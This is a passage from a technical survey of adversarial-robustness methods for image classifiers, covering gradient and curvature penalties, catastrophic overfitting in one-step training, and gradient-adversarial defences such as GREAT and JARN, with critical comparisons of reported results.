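Other differences between robust and ordinary gradients have proved less useful. For example, the adversarially trained transformer has unusually small gradients in the green channel. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on green-channel gradients, both clean and robust accuracy fell slightly.

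### Other norms and other kinds of model

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) replaces the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with its two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of the longest row. For a classifier, that row is the gradient of the class output most sensitive to the pixels, so the penalty concentrates on that class instead of summing over all of them. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, the penalty improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Updating it only once every few training steps kept most of the benefit and added almost no training time. Stronger attacks could still reduce the gains.

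*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises the network's sensitivity along a few directions, which it recalculates at each training step without differentiating with respect to the input. For images with 784 pixels, removing seven of these directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the damage, while removing seven random directions had almost no effect. An epoch takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, slightly less than three-step adversarial training. At large perturbation budgets, however, multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better than both this method and the gradient penalty.

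Outside image classification, gradient penalties are often meant to help models cope with noise rather than attacks, and resistance to ordinary noise is not evidence of resistance to attack. *RobustVLA* (2025) applies a Jacobian penalty to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, with the aim of keeping small errors in the observation from growing into large errors in the action. The penalty is the squared gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the observation, capped so that extreme values do not dominate training.

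Language models need a further change because text consists of discrete tokens, which cannot be altered by small amounts. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be. Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, build on methods that perturb embeddings along the gradient during training. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the adversarial examples on which the model performs worst. It substantially reduced the success of attacks on several models, while using a similar amount of computation to the earlier methods.

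WARDEN is a form of adversarial training and does not penalise the gradient. A gradient penalty on embeddings is possible, but it would limit the model's response only near the prompts used in training. Someone trying to get a language model to break its rules has no perturbation budget and can write an entirely different prompt.

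## Penalties on curvature and local linearity

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the training image, and the loss can be flat there but steep right beside it. The first-order expansion misses this, so it needs another term:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g · r + ½ · rᵀHr

H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Each entry is how fast one component of the gradient changes as one pixel value changes. The largest eigenvalue of H, written ν, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

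Suppose an attacker can shift an image by s in a single direction. Comparing two possible losses is enough to show the problem. The correct class has a probability above one half as long as the loss is below 0.693.

| Loss after a shift of s | Slope at the image | Slope at 8/255 | Loss at 8/255 | Shift at which the loss reaches 0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 10s | 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 15/255 |
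| 0.1 + 800s² | 0 | 50 | 0.89 | 7/255 |

The gradient penalty is lower for the curved loss than for the straight one because the curved loss has zero slope at the image, but only the straight loss is safe against perturbations of size 8/255. The zero slope also disables FGSM, which relies on the sign of the gradient. A gradient penalty can therefore leave an image vulnerable while preventing a one-step attack from revealing the weakness.

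### Curvature and the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how curvature affects the smallest successful perturbation. Let c be the gap between the loss at the image and the misclassification threshold. If the second-order expansion is accurate, their lower bound, slightly rearranged, is

‖r‖₂ ≥ 2c / (‖g‖₂ + √(‖g‖₂² + 2νc))

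When the curvature is zero, the bound is c/‖g‖₂, the first-order result. If c and ‖g‖₂ are both 1, the bound falls from 1 at zero curvature to 0.36 at a curvature of 10 and 0.13 at a curvature of 100. When the gradient is zero, the bound is √(2c/ν), which is 7/255 for the curved loss in the table.

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02.

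The same fine-tuning, 20 epochs on DeepFool examples, greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. It also made simple attacks almost as effective as complex ones, because when the loss is nearly linear, one step does most of the damage that 20 steps can do. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

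A linear loss is dangerous only if it is steep. If the loss is close to linear around an image, its slope is nearly the same throughout the neighbourhood, so keeping the slope small at the image protects the neighbourhood too. Encouraging local linearity therefore need not conflict with the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### CURE: penalising the change in gradient

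Moosavi-Dezfooli's group wanted to know whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, so they trained networks for low curvature directly. Computing H is impractical, since a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million second derivatives. Multiplying H by a single direction z is much cheaper, because the product is approximately the change in the gradient over a small step h, divided by h. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds this penalty to the loss:

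λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x + hz) − ∇ₓJ(x)‖₂², where z = sign(∇ₓJ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ₓJ(x))‖₂

Averaging over random directions would penalise all the eigenvalues of H, but only a few of them are large. CURE instead uses the sign of the gradient because curvature tends to be high in that direction. For the curved loss in the table, the slope is 1.6 at s = 0.001 and 17.6 at s = 0.011, so the penalty is large even though the slope at the first point is small. For the straight loss, the penalty is zero.

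The step size needs care in any reimplementation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give h = 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each value by only 0.03 levels. On a 0 to 1 scale, the same h would move each value by about 7 levels, which fits better with their aim of measuring how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood.

Ordinary networks were fine-tuned with the penalty for 20 epochs. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger Wide-ResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The penalty needs two backward passes per training step, whereas adversarial training with a strong attack needs about ten.

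Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%. Neither result suggests masked gradients. The CURE network's curvature closely matched that of the adversarially fine-tuned network, so low curvature seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

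### LLR: penalising the worst departure from a straight line

CURE checks one direction at one distance. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole budget for the point where the linear approximation is most wrong:

γ(ε, x) = maximum over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of |J(x + r) − J(x) − r · ∇ₓJ(x)|

The loss at any permitted point is then at most J(x) + |r · ∇ₓJ(x)| + γ. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both added terms:

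J(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |r* · ∇ₓJ(x)|

Here r* is the perturbation with the largest error. To find it, the training program starts at a random point within the budget and takes a few gradient steps that increase the error. PGD uses a similar search to maximise the loss instead.

Penalising γ alone already limits the slope, because cross-entropy can never be negative. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1, γ is 0.05, and the attacker's best first-order step raises the linear approximation by a. The opposite step lowers the approximation to 0.1 − a. The true loss there is at least zero and at most 0.05 above the approximation, so a cannot exceed 0.15. The loss anywhere within the budget is then at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30, which is low enough that no attack succeeds. Qin and colleagues prove a related result using a quadratic approximation. In practice, the search for γ may miss the worst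 point, so a measured value of 0.05 does not guarantee this bound.

The slope term still helped, since removing it lowered accuracy under the paper's strongest attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

LLR's advantage is that it can work with a very short search. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced a network with 0% robust accuracy, while four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%. LLR reached 44.5% with two steps, but only 1.6% with one.

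On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with two-step LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 TPU cores. The fivefold speedup depends on the choice of 30 steps for the baseline, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that far fewer might have been enough. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6% accuracy, but LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower. The best CIFAR-10 network also took considerable computation to train, since its search used 15 steps.

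### Bounding the effect of the Hessian

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the Hessian's operator norm, which is the largest change in gradient that a step of length 1 can cause if the curvature stays constant:

‖H‖ = maximum over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖Hv‖_q

They take the derivatives of f, the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of another class, so an overconfident network cannot lower the penalty by making its loss gradient vanish. Let K be the largest operator norm anywhere within a distance R of the image. Then any perturbation that closes the gap satisfies

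‖r‖ₚ ≥ min{ R, f(x) / (‖∇ₓf(x)‖_q + ½RK) }

For a constant K and the best choice of R, this bound has the same form as the one behind CURE, but it holds even when the function is not quadratic, because K covers the whole neighbourhood. That advantage is lost in training, where Mustafa and colleagues use the operator norm at the image itself because finding K would take too long.

For each wrong class, the program starts with a random vector v and takes ten gradient steps to increase ‖Hv‖, where H is the Hessian. It then penalises the resulting ‖Hv‖ together with the norm of the gap's gradient. Automatic differentiation can compute Hv without building H, but CIFAR-10 would need nine such searches per image.

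Mustafa and colleagues also tested CURE's shortcut on an undefended MNIST network and found that curvature along the gradient often underestimated the maximum curvature, sometimes by a lot. This may be less of a problem later in CURE training if the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature, as it does in adversarial fine-tuning.

Networks trained with this penalty resisted PGD better than networks with only a gradient penalty on the same logit gaps. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey images of clothing, they were less robust than adversarially trained networks except at the largest perturbation budgets. The experiments cover only Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, so they show that the penalty can work, but not how well it would work on colour photographs.

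### CURE and LLR under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included CURE and LLR in their 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All accuracies outside the "Clean" column are robust accuracies.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, Wide-ResNet | 86.28% | 55.70% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
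| CURE, Wide-ResNet | 83.11% | 41.72% | 47.69% | 38.50% | 41.4% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.65% | 43.46% | 33.70% | 36.3% |

The CURE networks lost 2.9 and 2.6 points, about as much as the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. Under APGD-CE alone, CURE's accuracy is almost exactly what its developers reported, so the drop comes from the attacks that aim at particular wrong classes. LLR's developers had already used such an attack, and the accuracy they reported held up.

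The small differences for CURE and LLR indicate that their original evaluations were sound and that their robustness does not depend on masked gradients. The weaker results for the gradient-free Square Attack also support this.

CURE's results are 5.5 and 10.3 points below those of Madry and colleagues. LLR's are 8.8 points above them, but much of that lead comes from better training. When Qin and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially, it reached 49.8% under their strongest attack, three points below LLR. Rice and colleagues stopped adversarial training early, and their network scored 53.42% in Croce and Hein's tests, slightly more than LLR.

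### Catastrophic overfitting

Curvature also explains catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw when they trained a transformer with one-step attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget, so it is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Within an epoch, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

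FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient keeps the same signs throughout the perturbation budget. Once the loss is curved enough that FGSM lands on a harmless point, training with FGSM no longer finds adversarial examples, and the training loss does not show that they still exist.

The same collapse happened even in a shallow network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so small random changes switched many neurons on or off. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

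Starting FGSM from a random point delays the problem. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Wong and colleagues, who introduced this fix, thought it helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason. Clipping the result back to the budget shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy when they stopped training before any collapse, compared with 45.6% with a random start.

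### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion add gradient alignment to the training objective. Their penalty, GradAlign, is

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η))]

where η is random noise within the budget and cos is cosine similarity. Unlike CURE, GradAlign ignores the lengths of the gradients and depends only on their directions. It supplements FGSM training instead of replacing it.

The table gives averages over five CIFAR-10 training runs. The robust accuracies are for PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at the same budget as in training.

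| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient penalty | 77.47% | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE penalty | 80.20% | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 33.24% |

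All three penalties prevent the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, results with the ordinary gradient penalty vary widely between runs, while CURE and GradAlign are stable. The second-order argument predicts this, since a larger budget lets the loss deviate further from its linear approximation at the image. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign scored 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255.

GradAlign needs double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. This is roughly as much computation as five-step PGD, measured in forward and backward passes. At 8/255, two-step PGD needs less computation and is slightly more robust. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs, although the experiments do not include five-step PGD.

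On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign did not improve the results. At 6/255, adding a random start caused a collapse within about three epochs, the opposite of its effect on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had enough computing resources to run each only once, so the results may be partly due to chance.

### Cheaper tests of linearity

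Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the protection without differentiating through gradients. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, they compared the logits at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then found that they could drop the comparison and simply add noise to the training images.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, test linearity with three values of the loss. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random point between them, m = (1 − α)a + αb. If the loss is linear, its value at m is the weighted average of the values at the ends, so ELLE penalises the squared difference:

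λ · [J(m) − (1 − α)J(a) − αJ(b)]²

The curved loss 0.1 + 800s² is 0.82 at both ends, s = −0.03 and s = 0.03, and 0.10 at m, halfway between them. The squared difference is 0.52, although the slope at m is zero. The calculation uses only losses, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only when the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, then lets the penalty fade. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared both versions with earlier penalties on a small residual network, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

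| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95% | 24.77% |

ELLE and ELLE-A took less than half as long to train as the earlier linearity penalties and were about as robust. None of the penalties matched ten-step PGD training, and at 16/255 the gap was at least 6 points. Keeping the loss nearly linear stops the collapse, but a one-step training attack is still weaker than a ten-step one.

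Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that some methods only postpone the collapse. A method can work for 30 epochs but fail in a 200-epoch run, or work at one budget but fail at a larger one. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the attack step, is one such method. Adding ELLE to it at 12/255 raised its AutoAttack score from 21.18% to 26.35%. N-FGSM alone scored 30.3% at that budget in the 2025 comparison of one-step methods, so the training recipe can matter as much as the penalty.

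*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also reports that N-FGSM collapses at large perturbation budgets and that linearity penalties help but require more computation. It tests another remedy, certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss within the budget.

### Preventing the collapse without a linearity penalty

In experiments on a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Several newer methods act on other symptoms of catastrophic overfitting.

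*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* focuses on training images for which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it, which could not happen if the loss were linear. A few such images appear before the collapse, and penalising them prevents it with almost no extra computation.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the attack step used in training. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient. The new step is optimal for a different norm and moves values with small gradients less. Training with it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took 1.42 times as long as FGSM training. With the ordinary FGSM step and the same recipe, one of three runs collapsed, but the other two reached 49.34%. The new step therefore made training more reliable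 and added about three points of clean accuracy, but it was little more robust than the successful FGSM runs.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to the fixed size of the attack step. They tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM at many budgets. Its accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255, so fewer attacks succeeded with the larger budget, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The network had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes but remained vulnerable to sizes in between.

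Curvature can also be monitored during one-step adversarial training with almost no extra computation. One-step training computes an input gradient to build the attack, then backpropagates from the attacked image to update the weights. Continuing that second calculation back to the pixels gives another input gradient, and the cosine similarity between the two indicates how much the loss curves between the points where they were computed. In one training run, this similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

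SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the next attack step. Let v be the slope at the attacked image along the attack direction, divided by the slope at the starting point and averaged over recent batches. The largest step allowed is

α* = α₀ / (1 − v), up to a fixed maximum

where α₀ is a base step size. If the slope falls to a fraction v of its original value over a distance α₀, a quadratic loss peaks at exactly this distance. With v = 0.99 the step can be 100 times α₀, and with v = 0.9 only 10 times. The program then draws a random step between zero and α* for each pixel value, so the network cannot adapt to a single size. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried with the same settings, and that it matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier one-step methods with higher clean accuracy.

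## Training against a second network that reads the gradients

The penalties so far apply a fixed formula to the gradient's size, direction or rate of change. Gradient-adversarial training instead uses a second network that learns during training which patterns to detect in the main network's gradients. In GREAT, from 2018, the second network is trained to predict an image's class from its gradient, and the main network is trained to prevent this by removing recognisable content from the gradient. In JARN, from 2019, the second network is trained to distinguish gradients from photographs, and the main network is trained to add recognisable content to its gradients so that the second network classifies them as photographs.

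### GREAT: hiding the class

White-box attacks nearly always start from the input gradient. Sinha, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, reasoned that a gradient with no information about the class would be of little use to an attacker. They also objected to gradient penalties, on the grounds that shrinking the gradient at the training images can leave the loss sharply curved nearby. A training step in GREAT (gradient adversarial training) goes as follows:

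1. The main network classifies an image x with correct label y, and the program computes the cross-entropy loss.
2. The program backpropagates to the pixels but keeps only the part of the gradient that comes from the correct class's logit: g = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y. Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and z_y is its logit. Sinha and colleagues got worse results with the full gradient.
3. The auxiliary network receives g, which has the same shape as the image, and guesses the class.
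4. The program adjusts the auxiliary network's weights, φ, to improve that guess.
5. The program backpropagates the auxiliary network's loss to g, multiplies the result by −α, and carries it on through the calculation of g to the main network's weights. Without the minus sign, this signal would make g easier to classify. With it, g becomes harder to classify.
6. The program updates the main network using both this reversed signal and the ordinary classification loss.

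Step 5 is called gradient reversal. It comes from domain adaptation, where it trains a network to use features that don't reveal which dataset an image came from. In GREAT it needs double backpropagation, because the signal passes through a gradient calculation. The two networks have these objectives:

main network: minimise over θ: J(θ, x, y) − α · J(φ, g, y)

auxiliary network: minimise over φ: J(φ, g, y)

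If this training succeeds on a ten-class dataset, the auxiliary network does no better than chance, with an accuracy of 10% and a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. Sinha and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for both networks and raised α gradually to 1 so that the main network could first learn to classify. At test time, an attacker faces only the main network. Sinha and colleagues also used gradient reversal or similar adversarial training to make a small network imitate a larger one's gradients, and to stop the tasks in a multi-task network from changing its shared layers in conflicting ways.

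### What a class-free gradient still gives away

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which gives the direction to move that pixel value, so an attacker doesn't need to recognise a class in the gradient. A gradient can look like random noise to a second network and still give every direction correctly. Ordinary undefended networks also have noisy-looking gradients, and FGSM works well on them.

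The condition that Sinha and colleagues wanted to enforce is stricter than fooling the auxiliary network. They wanted the gradient for an image to be the same whichever label the loss uses:

∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, ŷ) for every wrong label ŷ

The cross-entropy gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, minus the gradient of the labelled class's logit. Only the subtracted gradient depends on the label, so the condition holds only if all the logits have the same gradient. The average then equals the subtracted gradient, and the loss gradient is zero. Meeting the condition exactly would have the same effect as a perfect gradient penalty, and the same weakness away from the training image.

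The auxiliary network does not enforce even this. It receives one gradient per image, always for the correct label, so it never compares gradients for different labels on the same image. The main network can defeat it by making the gradients noisy. Sinha and colleagues did find that GREAT's gradients were very noisy and showed little of the object in the picture.

### GREACE: extra weight on easily confused classes

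Sinha and colleagues did not expect GREAT to be enough. Citing Athalye and colleagues, they wrote that GREAT obfuscates the gradient and leaves the network open to iterated attacks and universal perturbations. They therefore added gradient-adversarial cross-entropy (GREACE), which uses the auxiliary network's mistakes.

In ordinary training, the signal that reaches the logit of class k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A positive signal pushes the logit down. For each wrong class, GREACE adds a term:

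signal for wrong class k = pₖ + β · qₖ

Here qₖ is the probability that the auxiliary network assigns to class k from the gradient. Suppose the main network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for truck, while the auxiliary network gives 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for truck. With β = 2, the final value for CIFAR-10, the signal for "dog" rises from 0.06 to 0.86 and the signal for "truck" from 0.04 to 0.24. Training then acts most strongly on the wrong class whose gradients look most like a cat's, which should move the boundary between the two classes further from the picture. The full defence uses GREACE in place of the standard cross-entropy in the main network's objective.

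GREACE's added term could drive the logits far apart because, unlike the cross-entropy signal, it does not fade as the network becomes confident. If GREAT reduces the auxiliary network to guessing among ten classes, every wrong class gets an extra push of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 on every image, however well the main network already classifies it. Only the network's difficulty in fitting other images limits how far apart the logits move. If they move far enough, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Sinha and colleagues do not report the size of the logits, so it is unclear whether this happened.

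### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Sinha and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM and a ten-step version of it, using ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.2 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | One step | Ten steps | SVHN, clean | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.32% | 32.75% | 1.99% | 96.20% | 45.97% | 6.26% |
| One-step adversarial training | 89.91% | 56.88% | 16.73% | 94.92% | 58.70% | 8.41% |
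| GREAT | 91.95% | 47.51% | 15.45% | 95.58% | 45.95% | 5.95% |
| GREACE | 89.84% | 77.90% | 72.40% | 93.71% | 73.65% | 80.13% |
| GREAT and GREACE | 89.97% | 81.28% | 77.04% | 93.90% | 74.12% | 79.36% |

As its developers feared, GREAT alone helps against one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 but mostly fails against ten-step attacks. On SVHN it makes almost no difference. It also barely helps against a one-step attack aimed at a random wrong class on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 12.78% with GREAT and 10.43% without it. Its developers had expected it to help most against one-step attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, because they argued that the gradient would no longer be specific to any class.

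Nearly all the reported robustness therefore comes from GREACE. Adding GREAT to GREACE raises accuracy under the ten-step attack by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and lowers it by 0.8 points on SVHN.

### Reasons to doubt the high figures

On SVHN, the one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. With the full defence, accuracy was 74.12% under the one-step attack and 79.36% under the ten-step attack. With GREACE alone, the gap was wider, at 6.5 points.

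The CIFAR-10 figures are in the right order but hard to believe. Sinha and colleagues don't state the pixel scale. If values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the usual 8/255. The accuracy of 77.04% would then exceed that of today's best adversarially trained networks, which reach about 75% at 8/255, even though it came from a 2018 ResNet-18 that wasn't trained on adversarial examples. The budget may have been smaller, because many programs also divide pixel values by their standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 this is about 0.25, so 0.1 would correspond to about 6/255. Even then, the result would be remarkable for such a small network.

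The attacks also seem to have been faulty. When Sinha and colleagues aimed at the least probable class, the undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 72.89% accuracy after one step and 89.59% after ten. There was no defence to mask the gradient, so the ten-step attack must have been badly set up. On SVHN, one-step attacks aimed at a chosen class left the undefended network at 96.20%, exactly its clean accuracy. These attacks may not have changed the images at all, since ordinary FGSM halved the same network's accuracy at the same budget. Sinha and colleagues instead attribute the result to digits being easy to recognise.

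These faults matter because targeted attacks could have settled the question of overconfidence. The loss for a chosen wrong class keeps a large gradient even when the network is very confident in the correct class. The full defence kept 82.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ten-step attack aimed at a random class, but that attack was weaker than its one-step version on every network compared, including the undefended one.

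Sinha and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and found that the full defence's accuracy fell only slightly at large budgets. They took this as confirmation that the defence was robust, but it is more likely another sign that the attack was failing.

The comparison with adversarial training was also weak. Sinha and colleagues trained the baseline network on one-step attacks at ε = 0.2 and left half the images clean. Its accuracy fell from 56.88% against a one-step attack to 16.73% against a ten-step attack, which is consistent with catastrophic overfitting, a common problem in one-step training. The table omits multi-step adversarial training, which was already available.

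No adaptive attack on GREAT or GREACE appears to have been published. One would not be hard to carry out, because the finished defence is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no cleaning step, detector or randomness to get around. AutoAttack could run on it unchanged, and its logit-based loss would still work if the network were overconfident. Until someone does this, 77.04% is only an upper limit on the defence's robust accuracy, and probably well above the true figure.

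### The case for image-like gradients

Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks, viewed as pictures, loosely resemble the input image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. This led Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (JARN), to ask whether training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust.

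They drew support from a theorem that Etmann and three co-authors published in 2019. It is easiest to follow for a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x. The L2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is then

|w · x| / ‖w‖₂

This distance also measures alignment, because it is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient direction. For the image (1, 1) and weights (3, −1), the distance is 2/3.16 = 0.63. With weights (1, 1), which point the same way as the image, it is 2/1.41 = 1.41, the full length of the image. No other weights put the boundary further away. For this kind of classifier, a gradient that looks more like the image means more robustness.

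For a neural network, the theorem gives only an inequality:

ρ(x) ≤ |x · g| / ‖g‖₂ + C / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits, C is a positive constant, and ρ is the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. The right-hand side is an upper bound, so if it is 5, ρ may be 5 or 0.1. The theorem therefore suggests why robust networks tend to have aligned gradients, but it does not show that aligning the gradients makes a network robust. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the link weakens for non-linear networks and rely on experiments to support their claim. They also suggest that if gradients have to look like clean images, an attacker has fewer ways to reach a high loss.

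### How JARN works

JARN stands for Jacobian adversarially regularised network. Its "Jacobian" is the input gradient of the loss, not the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Here the classifier acts as the generator, and its gradients are the pictures:

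1. The program adds random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, classifies the image and computes the input gradient.
2. A small adaptor network turns the gradient into something with the value range of an image. It is a single layer that mixes the three colour values at each pixel and squashes the result into a fixed range.
3. The discriminator, D, receives either a real training image x or an adapted gradient x′, and outputs the probability that it is real.
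4. The program updates the classifier and the adaptor to fool the discriminator, and updates the discriminator to resist. On CIFAR-10 the discriminator gets one update for every 20 of the classifier's.

The adaptor is there because gradients and photographs have very different distributions of values. Without it, the discriminator could separate them at a glance and the classifier would get no useful training signal. The contest adds this term to the classifier's loss, with a weight λ of 1 on CIFAR-10:

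λ · { average of ln D(x) + average of ln(1 − D(x′)) }

When the discriminator can do no better than guess, D is ½ everywhere and the sum in braces reaches its minimum, −ln 4. This happens whenever the adapted gradients, taken together, have the same distribution as real images. Chan and colleagues prove it for the case where the adapted gradient equals the input image. The discriminator receives one picture at a time, without the image that a gradient came from. If the gradient for a cat looked like a photograph of a truck, the discriminator could not detect the mismatch, but the theorem about alignment would no longer apply.

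The training also doesn't constrain the gradient's size, because the adaptor can scale a large gradient down or a small one up before the discriminator receives it. The first-order damage from an attack depends directly on that size.

Chan and colleagues found that using JARN only for the last quarter of training worked about as well as using it throughout. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were as follows, with the number of PGD steps in the column headings:

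| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| JARN and one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
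| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

About half of JARN's 15.5% accuracy under attack could come from the noise in step 1, since noise alone gives 7.48%. Chan and colleagues conclude that image-like gradients protect better than small ones, but their gradient penalty was probably too weak for a fair test. The network they trained with it has higher clean accuracy than the undefended network. Finlay and Oberman's penalised networks lost several points of clean accuracy and kept up to 41% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget.

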